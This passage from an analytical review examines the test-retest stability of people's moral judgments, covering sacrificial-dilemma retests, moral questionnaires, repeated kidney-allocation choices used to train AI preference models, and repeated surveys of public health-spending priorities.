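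Close calls would also produce repeated switching. Suppose a participant approves of a sacrifice with the same probability, p, every week, and each answer is independent of the last. She is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, since both sequences have a probability of p(1 − p). In the first case she returns to yes with a probability of p, and in the second she returns to no with a probability of 1 − p. After switching once, she therefore has a 50% chance on average of switching back the next week, whether she is evenly torn or has a firm view from which she occasionally slips.

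If everyone answered in this way and 14% reversed over each interval, half of those who reversed the first time would reverse again, compared with about 8% of the others (7 out of 86). The odds ratio would be about 11. If all changes were lasting and happened to people at random, the ratio would be about 1. The observed ratios lie in between, but they don't directly measure the mix of lasting and passing changes, because the researchers' statistical model also allows for some people and some dilemmas being less stable in general. Since the model accounts for these general differences, the result suggests that particular people wavered on particular dilemmas.

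The direction of the changes is more informative than their frequency. Rehren found that for each point a rating rose between the first two sessions, it tended to fall by 0.39 points before the third. This fall would be zero if all changes were lasting and 0.5 points if all were temporary. It would not be a full point because a rise can come from an unusually low first rating or an unusually high second one, and only a high second rating makes a later fall likely.

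A value of 0.39 is 78% of 0.5. If second ratings were no noisier than first ratings, at least 78% of the variance in the first set of changes was temporary. The rest may have been lasting. This calculation simplifies by treating each rating as a lasting view plus independent noise, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people in the sample changed their minds for good.

Rehren points out that participants might have changed their judgment for a reason in the second week and then, on further reflection, changed it back in the third. He says his tests could have supported the explanation that people changed their judgments for reasons, but cannot reject it.

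Thinking styles provided the next test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected that if people were changing their minds for reasons, reflective and open-minded people would change more often. In the third session, participants therefore completed three short measures. One asked whether they took account of evidence against their beliefs, and another whether they enjoyed hard thinking. The third set them problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. (The ball costs five cents.)

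None of the scores predicted whether people changed their ratings, but two were weakly related to reversals. People who enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more often, and those who did well on the problems reversed slightly less often. We can conclude little from this, partly because the five questions about enjoying thought correlated poorly with one another, so that score was crude. More importantly, reflective people may have considered the relevant arguments before first answering, which would give them less reason to change their answer later.

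When asked, 46.5% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one of them as a result. Those who reported a change of mind and also changed at least one rating accounted for 16.7% of all changes over the first interval and 18.8% of reversals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider these shares small, and they are. But the comparison with 16.2% is stronger evidence against the reasons explanation. People who said they had changed their minds made up about a sixth of the sample and contributed about a sixth of the changes, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else. Even their changes may have had little to do with the reasons they remembered.

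However, the question asked only about thinking and discussion outside the study. A participant who reread Gas, noticed something she had overlooked and changed her answer on the spot would have said no. People are also often wrong about what influenced their judgments, as the researchers acknowledge.

The results make it unlikely that most reversals were lasting changes of mind prompted by reflection between sessions. They do not show whether people were torn, inattentive, affected by their circumstances or persuaded for a few days by something they noticed while reading. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest an experiment in which some participants read arguments against their judgments between sessions. That would show whether reasons *can* change these judgments, but to explain unprompted changes, researchers would still need to know what participants were thinking as they answered.

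### Scores built from many answers

Moral judgments often look more stable in studies that combine a person's answers into one score. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues tested 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. Participants' average answers to five yes-or-no dilemmas had a correlation of 0.66 between the two tests, which the researchers described as highly consistent.

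A person's average score can be stable even when their individual answers are not, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If Helzer's five dilemmas all measured a single leaning towards sacrifice, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of 0.66 for the average would correspond to only 0.28 for one yes-or-no answer. If each person's view of one dilemma were unrelated to their view of the others, averaging would not improve reliability, and a single answer would also have a reliability of 0.66.

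In two further experiments, with 130 and 327 participants, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each person across eight contexts known to affect how readily people approve of sacrifices. They report that people largely kept their positions relative to one another and that combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent. The formula would predict a reliability of 0.93 for 32 answers if they all reflected a common leaning, so the result fits the view that people have such a leaning.

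A psychologist could use a stable leaning to find out whether people who approve of sacrifices also give more to charity. It would be less useful for finding out whether a particular person approved of pushing the switch in the Gas dilemma, where a fifth of participants gave opposite answers a week apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object to studies that classify people as utilitarians based on one dilemma, since about one participant in seven would get a different label the following week.

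### Moral questionnaires

Sacrificial dilemmas might be a poor guide to how stable other moral judgments are. Researchers design them to set two strong moral considerations against each other, so Rehren expected people to waver over them more than over ordinary moral statements. To check, he compared his results with retests of two questionnaires.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people base their morality on avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Half of its 30 items are statements to agree or disagree with, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and returning favours. Both are mainly about general principles, so agreeing with their statements is somewhat different from making a moral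 judgment about a described case. The table also includes the dilemma studies for comparison and two more specialised questionnaires discussed below.

| What people answered | People | Interval | Test-retest correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 | single ratings |
| Five dilemmas (Helzer and colleagues) | 122 | at least 8 days | 0.66 | average score |
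| Moral Foundations (Graham and colleagues) | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | average scores |
| Moral Foundations (Curry and colleagues) | 137 | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 | average scores |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi and colleagues) | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | single statements |
| The same people, next interval | 127 | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | single statements |
| Morality-as-Cooperation (Curry and colleagues) | 137 | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 | average scores |
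| Breadth of moral concern | 307 | 5 weeks | 0.61 | questionnaire score |
| Moral importance of being rational | 196 | 2 or 4 months | 0.77 | questionnaire score |

Rehren concludes that judgments about dilemmas are not unusually unstable, since their correlations fall in the middle of the range. The table supports this only loosely, because some correlations compare averages of several answers and others compare single answers. The published correlations from Graham and Curry use each person's average score on a foundation. For Hatemi's survey, Rehren had the data and calculated a correlation for each statement, then averaged those correlations.

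Single ratings of dilemmas were about as stable as many of the average scores, even though average scores have the advantage of combining several answers. But agreement with single statements in Hatemi's survey was at least as stable after two and a half years as the average dilemma rating was after a week. Correlations also depend on how much the people in a sample differ from one another. Graham's participants were students with an average age of 20, while Curry's averaged 53, and the two studies got quite different results from the same questionnaire.

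Reversal rates avoid that difficulty. In Hatemi's survey, 13% to 20% of people, depending on the foundation, switched between agreeing and disagreeing with a given statement after two and a half years, and 10% to 15% did so over the following year. These rates are close to the 14% and 12% for dilemmas. However, the questionnaire has no neutral answer, so anyone who changes sides on it counts as a reversal, whereas some of the people who judged the dilemmas moved only as far as "neither". Allowing for this, people seem to have been at least as likely to change their judgments of the dilemmas in a week as other people were to change their answers to general statements in two and a half years.

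The two sets of rates are similar, which suggests that much of the inconsistency is already present after a week and that later changes add comparatively little. If views drifted steadily, reversals should become more common with time. Rehren's figures for the direction of change support the same conclusion. In Hatemi's survey, each point of change over the first interval was followed by a move of 0.32 points in the opposite direction over the second. By the same reasoning as before, about 64% of the variance in the first changes was temporary. That is still most of it, but less than the 78% for the dilemmas, as one would expect over years. Because the two surveys used different questions and different people, this evidence about the passage of time is only suggestive.

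*Moralized Rationality* compared two retest intervals using the same questionnaire, which measured how far people regard relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. The correlation was 0.75 for people retested after two months and 0.79 for those retested after four, so stability did not fall with the longer wait. With about 100 people in each group, though, the comparison would probably have missed a fall from 0.80 to 0.70. In Hatemi's survey, the shorter interval had the higher correlations, but it also came second. The dilemma ratings were also more stable over their second interval, which was no shorter than the first, so repetition may have contributed to both increases.

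Some moral questionnaires produce less stable scores. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports a correlation of 0.61 over five weeks for a scale that measures how widely people extend their moral concern. That figure covers only the 54% of original participants who completed the second survey.

Older research on moral development produced equally mixed results. Lawrence Kohlberg and his followers presented people with moral dilemmas to assess how maturely they reasoned. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite test-retest correlations for two instruments from this tradition: 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview and 0.72 for the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure. Both instruments mainly score the reasons people give, so retests reveal little about whether people repeat their verdicts. A woman might say on Monday that a man should steal a drug to save his wife, because life matters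 more than property, and on Friday that he should not, because laws protect everyone. She might get the same score both times.

### Changing the wording

The retests kept the cases essentially the same. Many other studies change the wording but not the facts, for example by describing a policy in terms of the lives it would save or the lives that would be lost. Psychologists call the resulting differences framing effects. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording in moral judgment and found that groups that read different versions differed by an average of half a standard deviation. The true average may be smaller, since experiments that find an effect are easier to publish.

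Comparing this figure with the 14% reversal rate does not show which source of instability is worse, because most of these experiments give each version to different people and so measure only net change. If ratings follow a bell curve and half of one group approves, a difference of half a standard deviation means that 69% of the other group approves. At least 19% of people would then answer differently under the two wordings. Many more might do so, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

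Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) similarly argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups is not enough to estimate the extent of framing effects or to decide what they imply about the reliability of moral judgments. They therefore tested four types of framing effect by showing the different versions to the same people, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

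Retests show that some people change their answer even when the wording stays the same, so not every reversal in a study that shows people two versions of a dilemma is due to the new wording. Suppose 24% of participants reverse when they see a reworded dilemma a week later. If 14% would have reversed with the original wording, the new wording accounts for only 10 percentage points. A study that tests both versions in one sitting would need a different baseline, because people remember their answers better after five minutes than after a week and may want to appear consistent. The cleanest design would give half the participants the same wording twice and the other half two different wordings, with the same delay for both.

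Unlike plain repetition, a change in framing tends to push people in the same direction, so its effects are less likely to cancel out across a group. In the six studies in *Moral preference reversals*, a total of 719 participants judged two acts. One was directly killing a person to save many others, and the other was killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse when they rated the acts separately, but the group's ranking reversed when they saw both acts together, even when the same people did both tasks.

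### Whether the changes cancelled out

The dilemma retests cannot show whether the group's answers were stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report how many people reversed on each dilemma and how far they moved, but not the average rating in each session or the number who moved each way. Rehren's code records the direction of every reversal, then drops it before the analysis. The test-retest correlations cannot reveal a group shift either, because they would be the same if everyone's rating had fallen by a point.

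The published figures set limits on how far the group could have moved. On Gas, 20% of participants reversed and another 8% moved from one side to "neither". If they had all abandoned the same side, support for that side would have fallen by 28 percentage points in a week. If each reversal was equally likely to go either way, the typical net change from reversals would have been less than 3 points. On Transplant, the largest possible change was about 10 points. Under most of the explanations that fit the repeated switching, we would expect a small net change, but that is an inference from the behaviour of individuals. These retests establish only that individual judgments change. Both papers describe the same surveys, and the data are public, so comparing the group averages would take little more than adding up the ratings for each session.

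## Repeated kidney-allocation choices

Two or three answers to a dilemma can show that someone changed sides, but they give little evidence of how firmly she usually favours one side. Boerstler and colleagues put some of their kidney pairs to the same people up to 20 times, enough to distinguish an occasional slip from constant wavering. Their questions are also closer to the ones AI developers ask. In a sacrificial dilemma, people judge whether someone should act or do nothing, while in a kidney pair they choose between two actions. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people make these two kinds of judgment differently, so the dilemma results might not have applied to kidney choices.

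### The design

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani and colleagues, reports a larger, later study by most of the same team. In all three, participants made 60 choices per session, each between two fictional patients who needed the same kidney. The researchers drew the features of most patients at random. Two pairs in each session were attention checks, and six others were repeated in every session. Each time, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left.

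| | Study One | Study Two | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Sessions offered | 10 in two weeks | 10 in two weeks | 5, about two days apart |
| Showings of a repeated pair per session | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| People who took part | 30 | 82 | 1,410 |
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Answers that departed from a person's usual one | 0.5–10% | 0.4–14% | 6–20% |

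The patients in Study One differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, past serious crimes and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Study Two used the five features that described Patient A and Patient B at the start. Keswani and colleagues used nearly all of these features together and added the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

In Study Two, participants also had to confirm each choice in a window before continuing. They went back to change a choice less than 2% of the time, even on the hardest pairs. Pressing the wrong button therefore explains little of the instability, unless people confirmed without looking.

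### Easy pairs and contested pairs

Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six repeated pairs in each study to be easy and three to divide people. In Study One, two of the three pairs meant to divide people did not.

| Repeated pair | Split of all answers | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy pairs | about 99 to 1 | 99–99.5% |
| Study One, meant to be contested | 92 to 8 | 95.3% |
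| Study One, meant to be contested | 92 to 8 | 93.9% |
| Study One, contested | 59 to 41 | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three easy pairs | more than 99 to 1 | 99–99.6% |
| Study Two, contested | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |
| Study Two, contested | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Study Two, contested | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |

The 99% stability on the easy pairs is less informative than it looks. If 99% of all answers favour one patient, at most 1% can depart from a person's usual choice, so average stability has to be about 99%. On the 53 to 47 pair, people could have been anything from perfectly steady to completely random, and their answers departed from their usual choice 13.6% of the time. (The abstract gives 10–18% for controversial pairs, but the tables show 10–14%.) The conversion explained earlier implies that two answers to this pair from the same person would differ about 19% of the time, close to the 20% of participants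 who reversed on the Gas dilemma.

Participants varied a lot around these averages. On the 53 to 47 pair, 15 people always chose the same patient. Another eight chose the patient they usually favored less than 70% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin. These counts are approximate because their source table adds up to 55 people, while the analysis covers 52. Only five of the 52 always gave the same answer on all six repeated pairs.

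Keswani and colleagues chose repeated pairs that varied in how many trade-offs they involved. In one of the harder pairs, Patient A has waited seven years and is a normal weight, while Patient B has waited three years and is underweight. But B has two children to support, while A has none, and B's body is less likely to reject the kidney (a 2% chance, compared with 5% for A). The patients are otherwise alike, and each would gain ten years of life.

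The researchers describe the two easiest pairs as having seven features in favour of one patient and one in favour of the other, and the two hardest as having four on each side. The feature values in Keswani and colleagues' extended version match this description for only one of the easy pairs and one of the hard pairs. The other easy pair divides six to two and the other hard pair five to three, assuming that more work hours and fewer drinks count in a patient's favour. This doesn't affect the main finding that people were much steadier on the two easiest pairs than on the other four.

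The 20% instability on the least stable pair is also more than half the rate that random answers would produce. Most participants answered each pair between six and ten times, and over so few answers, people choosing by coin toss would depart from their own most common answer only 34–38% of the time.

Participants in this study may have been less steady than those in Study Two because they had eight features to consider instead of five. The difference may also be due to recruitment. Boerstler and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only people who had completed at least 50 previous tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. Keswani and colleagues recruited through Qualtrics, a survey company, and describe no such requirement. The two papers don't provide enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

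### Difficulty predicts instability

The most likely reason for changing an answer is that the choice was close. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and calculated the gap between that participant's scores for the two patients. On the contested pairs in Study Two, people with a larger gap gave more consistent answers (correlation 0.43). The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for some people being more consistent than others in general.

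Part of this correlation could arise because the researchers fitted each model to all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated pairs. Someone who kept switching on a pair would have contributed up to 20 almost evenly divided answers, which would have pulled the two patients' fitted scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, and still found that people were less stable on pairs whose fitted scores were close.

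Careless participants pose another problem. A person who often answers at random ends up with small weights on every feature, so every pair seems to be a difficult choice for her. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size to correct for this. Keswani and colleagues don't mention rescaling, but their analysis allows for general differences in stability between people. Together the two studies are good evidence that difficulty predicts instability, because each addresses a weakness in the other. They don't prove that difficulty causes instability, because neither team made the same choice harder for some participants than for others.

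The number of features on which two patients differ is a poor guide to how hard the choice is. In Study Two, the patients differ in all five features in all three contested pairs and in one of the easy pairs, where stability was 99%. In that easy pair, though, four of the five features favour the same patient.

Haste is not a good explanation either. On the 53 to 47 pair, participants took 9.1 seconds on average to give their usual answer and 13.7 seconds to give the other one, and the other two contested pairs showed the same pattern. This suggests that most departures were not careless clicks. It doesn't mean that longer thought makes answers less stable, since people presumably hesitated because they were torn. Both teams discarded unusually slow answers before their analysis, which may have made participants look slightly steadier than they were.

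The link between difficulty and instability is a problem for anyone modeling a person's moral views because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the most informative answers are also the least stable. When one patient is better in almost every respect, the choice reveals little about how someone weighs a child against five more years of life. Close calls reveal much more because they show where one consideration begins to outweigh another.

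### Comparing models from different sessions

Only six of the pairs appeared in every session, but the other choices also contain information about consistency. Boerstler and colleagues used all of them to measure model stability, the agreement between models fitted to one person's different sessions. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as the Bradley-Terry model does.

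| Average agreement between models | Study One: random forest | Study One: logistic regression | Study Two: random forest | Study Two: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Models trained on at most 60 choices each can disagree even when a person's approach stays the same, so the 80.9% does not mean that people changed their approach in 19% of cases. The researchers tested this by replacing the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule. The rule for Study Two gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, then breaks ties by the number of dependents, and so on down a list. Random forests trained on different sessions of these artificial answers agreed 88–89% of the time, so that is the agreement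 to expect from a perfectly consistent person. Real participants fell 7 to 9 points short of it.

Even this may overstate the participants' inconsistency. Waiting time has four possible values, so it alone decides three quarters of random pairs under the fixed rule. A person who weighs five features in exactly the same way every day would probably be harder for a model to learn from 60 choices. With logistic regression, which can represent such weighing directly, the shortfall is only 5.5 to 6.6 points. A fairer baseline would give each simulated participant a real participant's weights and have it apply them consistently.

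The steadiest participant in Study Two had 89.6% agreement with random forests, slightly above the average for the fixed rule. The least steady had 62.8%, far below the rule's worst result of 82.2%. The averages therefore include both people who may not have changed their approach at all and people who were very inconsistent.

Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. With random forests, the difference was 5.7 points in Study One and 6.2 in Study Two (the text gives 6.6, but the table does not support it). But the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people were each trained on all of a participant's sessions, which could mean 600 choices, while the models of the same person were each trained on one session. Training on less data makes a model's predictions more variable, which lowers agreement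 between models of the same person. If the researchers had also compared single sessions from different people, the gap would very likely have been larger.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues also compared models from different sessions, using a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then split participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were on the repeated pairs and once by how well their session models agreed.

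| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relying more on the most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, starting from a more complex approach |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Little change; many features considered throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Large changes in the importance of features |

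The researchers inferred the proposed mechanisms from changes in the fitted models. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions, then calculated the entropy of those contributions. Entropy is zero if only one feature contributes and reaches its maximum, about 2.1 for eight features, if all contribute equally. Among people with steadier answers, entropy fell from session to session, so they appeared to simplify their approach. Choices alone cannot show whether these people were getting tired or working out what they cared about.

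People with less steady answers but consistent models continued to use many features in much the same way. We would expect this inconsistency from someone whose priorities stay the same but who faces many close decisions. These people are the study's best example of answers varying while the weights behind them hardly change.

The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker. The 153 people who were less steady on both measures appeared to change how much importance they gave to each feature. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the size of this shift. But they measured the shift as a running total of squared changes between sessions, which cannot fall and would rise even if a person's priorities stayed the same and random answers made each model slightly different. It is more useful to compare how fast the total grew in each group. It grew quickly in this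 one, but the researchers acknowledge that noisy answers would also have that effect. These participants answered faster than those with unsteady answers and steady models, which fits the idea that at least some of them were less careful.

The groups are also relative, because a median split labels half of the participants less steady no matter how consistent everyone is, and people just above and below the median hardly differ. For the session models, the published formula adds up agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions, participants who completed all five would have tended to score higher than those who completed three. The four groups are best seen as a convenient way to describe the data, since nothing in the analysis shows that people come in four types.

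### How well AI models predicted the choices

Keswani and colleagues next trained three AI models to predict the choices. Two were neural networks that learned from a single participant's answers. One of these gave each patient a score, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The third was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained on half of everyone's pooled answers.

The scoring network made about 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. Some difference was inevitable, since the researchers had grouped people by how unpredictable their answers were. But a gap this large shows that a system tested only on its average accuracy could serve some users much worse than others.

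With GPT-2, the pooled language model, the gap was only 0.05. But GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, and the steadiest people lost most of their advantage. Its error rate for them was 0.03 higher than for the two mixed groups. The steadiest people tended to rely on few features. Perhaps these features differed from person to person, and a single model for everyone could not learn them.

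The researchers also tested whether the individual models became less accurate with time. In the regression for scoring networks trained on the first session, the error rate starts at about 14% for the steadiest group and 24% for the least steady group, and rises about twice as fast for the least steady group. The researchers trained models on each of four sessions, and for three of those sessions the least steady group's errors increased significantly with time. If people only wavered at random around fixed priorities, a model would make many errors but would not keep getting worse. The increase therefore suggests that some participants' priorities shifted over the two weeks, or that they answered more carelessly as the study went on.

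An earlier attempt to use stability in prediction had little success. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used two datasets from the same Duke University group. The first has the same four features and number of participants as Study One, so it probably contains the same answers and is not independent evidence. They used three machine-learning methods to build a separate model for each participant, a "group-level" model trained on everyone together, and a "stability-level" model that added a measure of how consistently each participant had answered.

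All of the models were 86–92% accurate. Adding the stability measure to the group model changed its accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently did best, but on the second dataset one method was 90.9% accurate with both group models and 89.9% accurate with the individual ones. The group model may have done so well partly because its inputs for the first dataset included the participant's city and the time of day. With only 30 people, those details could help identify who was answering.

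The name "group-level" can also be misleading, because the model is trained on everyone's answers but predicts one person's answer at a time. Its accuracy does not show whether the group as a whole would make the same choice again.

### How people describe their choices

Choices and response times give only indirect evidence of what people are thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 members of the American public, who explained their reasoning as they chose between pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were contested ones that Boerstler and colleagues had used, with a line about past crimes added.

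Most participants first simplified the choice by ignoring features they thought irrelevant, usually including working hours, and differences that seemed too small to matter. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life instead. Others considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. If the choice was still hard, some decided by the most important remaining feature and others gave each patient points.

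These shortcuts suggest how an answer can change without any change in values. Two participants chose between the underweight Patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, and the obese Patient B, who would gain 20. Both found the considerations closely balanced. One chose B for the extra years of life, while the other felt that the advantages cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. The same person could easily use different tie-breakers on different days. A cut-off could also produce different answers if two years of waiting seems negligible one day and just enough to matter the next.

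During the interview, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the operation. Two reconsidered the importance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. These changes look more like reasoned revisions than slips, though the questions may have prompted them. The proportion cannot be compared with the surveys' instability rates, because these people revised a general opinion rather than answering the same pair again.

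Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted to know more about the patients before deciding. Keswani and colleagues note that people may fill such gaps with different assumptions at different times. Someone might imagine Patient A's elderly dependent as frail one week and healthy the next, and so give different answers to the same case.

Participants' own accounts are not always accurate either. In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues asked people who had completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them. Ratings from the groups with the steadiest answers matched their fitted models least well. These groups seemed to rely on very few features but reported using more, so people can answer consistently without knowing exactly which features influence their answers.

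### Who took part, and what was at stake

Many people dropped out. Of the 82 people recruited for Study Two, 52 gave the 300 answers needed for the analysis and only 29 gave all 600. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 of 1,410 people (29%) completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 (9%) completed all five. Dropout may make people look steadier than they are, as in other retests. But those who stayed made hundreds of similar choices, and boredom may have made their answers more erratic than if they had answered once a month.

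The participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, so none of them had to live with the consequences. On the contested pairs in Study Two, their median response time was only 6 or 7 seconds. A transplant doctor might be more consistent from having applied the same criteria for years, but she might also notice complications that a layperson would miss, and so find more of the cases close. Both teams say that professionals could give different results, and Boerstler and colleagues say the same of patients. Real stakes would probably reduce carelessness, but they would not change how evenly matched two patients are.

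The studies also covered no more than about two weeks. They help show whether a developer can trust a single survey session, but they provide much less evidence about whether people's priorities will be the same five years later, when a hospital might still be using the system.

### What the studies leave open about the group

Boerstler and colleagues state that they did not assess the stability of participants' combined judgments. The nearest they come is their doubt that Patient A was really the group's choice on the pair that split 52.9% to 47.1%. The earlier noise calculation supports that doubt for one round of voting by 52 people, but not for 1,000. (They put the average instability on this pair at 14.6%, but it should be 13.6%.)

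The 52.9% also counts answers, not people, and the two could favour different patients. Suppose that everyone gave the same number of answers and was equally stable, at 86.4%. If a is the share of people who usually chose Patient A, then

0.864a + 0.136(1 − a) = 0.529

which gives a = 0.54, or about 28 of the 52 people. But the people who favoured A may have been more or less steady than those who favoured B. At one extreme, 39% of participants always chose A, while the other 61% usually chose B but did so only 78% of the time. At the other, 34% always chose B and the remaining 66% chose A about 80% of the time. Both extremes produce the published split and the published stability. So these two figures cannot tell us whether most participants usually favoured A or B, although the researchers could find out from the individual answers.

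These figures also don't show whether the group's choice changed between sessions. A share of 52.9% over two weeks could mean that A received about 53% every day, or 60% in the first week and 46% in the second. Keswani and colleagues likewise report only whole-study figures for how much participants agreed on each repeated pair, and the extended version of their paper doesn't give group shares by session either.

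The interviews allow a very rough comparison between different groups of people. Twelve of the 20 interviewees chose Patient A on the 53 to 47 pair, and 14 did so on what appears to be the pair that split 63 to 37 in Study Two. Both results are about 7 points higher than in the survey, which is well within the margin of error for 20 people. They are consistent with either a stable public view or a considerable change in it.

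A proper test would compare the share of people choosing each patient in every session, counting only those who took part in all the sessions being compared. Otherwise, the share could change just because some people had left. Keswani and colleagues recorded session numbers with participants' answers and have released data from the study, so anyone could run this test if the public files include those numbers. With 404 people answering each pair twice per session, and a stability of 80%, random wavering would typically move the group's share by about 2 percentage points from one session to the next. A real shift of 5 or 6 points should be visible.

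## Repeated surveys of public priorities in health and spending

Health economists have long asked the public which treatments and programmes deserve funding, and a few have given the same people the same survey twice. They usually use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between described options and researchers infer how much weight they give each feature. The kidney surveys work in much the same way, but their researchers mostly wanted to model each person. Health economists usually want one set of weights for a whole population, so their retests often include the group figures that the kidney studies lack.

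### How choices become weights

Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst (2013), in *Choosing vs. allocating*, asked students, university staff and health workers in England and Canada which of two health programmes they would fund if they could fund only one. The programmes cost the same but differed in the number and age of the patients, their health before and after treatment, how long they would live without it and how many years they would gain. The researchers tried to vary these features independently. If the programme for younger patients had always added more years of life, nobody could have told whether people chose it for the patients' age or for the added years.

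The next step is to find the weights that make the choices people made as probable as possible. In this survey, each year of life gained added 0.086 to a programme's score, and each year of the patients' age subtracted 0.008. These numbers can't be compared directly because the gains ranged from 1 to 10 years, while the ages ranged from 10 to 70. Over the full range, years of life gained could change the score by 9 × 0.086 = 0.77 and age by 60 × 0.008 = 0.48, so years of life mattered more. If the survey had offered gains of only 1 to 5 years, their largest effect would have been 0.34, and age would have mattered more even though nobody's views had changed. A retest must therefore use the same ranges as the original survey.

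Surveys of this kind often ask each person only five to fifteen questions, too few to estimate precisely how much weight that person gives each feature. Researchers therefore measure individual stability by counting how many choices each person repeats. For group stability, they fit weights to everyone's choices in each wave and compare the weights across waves. Many use a mixed logit model, which assumes that each feature's weight varies from person to person and estimates its average and spread.

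### Vaccine priorities before and during a lockdown

Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, ran the same experiment twice in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in December 2019 and April 2020. Respondents chose ten times between two vaccination programmes competing for public money. The programmes were equally safe and cost the same. They differed in how many deaths, lifelong illnesses and short illnesses they would prevent, and in how much treatment and lost work they would save. They also differed in whether the people at risk lived below the poverty line, how certain it was that the vaccine worked, and whether it would help to eradicate the disease. Deciding whose illness the public should pay to prevent comes close to a moral judgment, although some respondents may have been thinking of their own families.

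The analysis covers 1,636 people in December and 1,127 in April, including 612 who took part both times. The researchers had discarded 35% of all responses because people rushed, typed nonsense in the comment boxes, always picked the same side or failed a warm-up question in which one programme was plainly better.

| Feature | Weight in December, same 612 people | Weight in April, same 612 people | Change, same 612 people | Change, all respondents |
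|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each death prevented | 0.924 | 0.642 | −31% | −31% |
| Each lifelong illness prevented | 0.082 | 0.089 | +9% | +15% |
| Each short illness prevented | 0.007 | 0.009 | too small to compare after rounding | too small to compare after rounding |
| Patients below the poverty line | 17.4 | 17.5 | +1% | +1% |
| Helps to eradicate the disease | 36.6 | 42.1 | +15% | +30% |
| Vaccine certain to work | 36.0 | 41.3 | +15% | +34% |

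Savings had no detectable influence in either wave. The changes for deaths, eradication and certainty were statistically significant among all respondents, but only the fall for deaths was significant among the 612 who answered twice.

Luyten and Kessels consider these changes relatively small, given how much life in Belgium had changed. The order of importance did stay much the same, with deaths falling from fourth to fifth among the six features, judging by the published test statistics. But a ranking can stay similar while the trade-offs people would accept change a lot. The model adds the eradication weight for a programme that would help to eradicate the disease and subtracts it for one that would not, so eradication makes a difference of twice the weight. In December, helping to eradicate a disease was therefore worth 2 × 36.6/0.924, or about 79 deaths prevented. In April it was worth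 about 131. These are ratios of average weights, and people differed widely, so they do not describe a typical respondent. A ministry that used these ratios to choose between vaccines would still reach different decisions in April.

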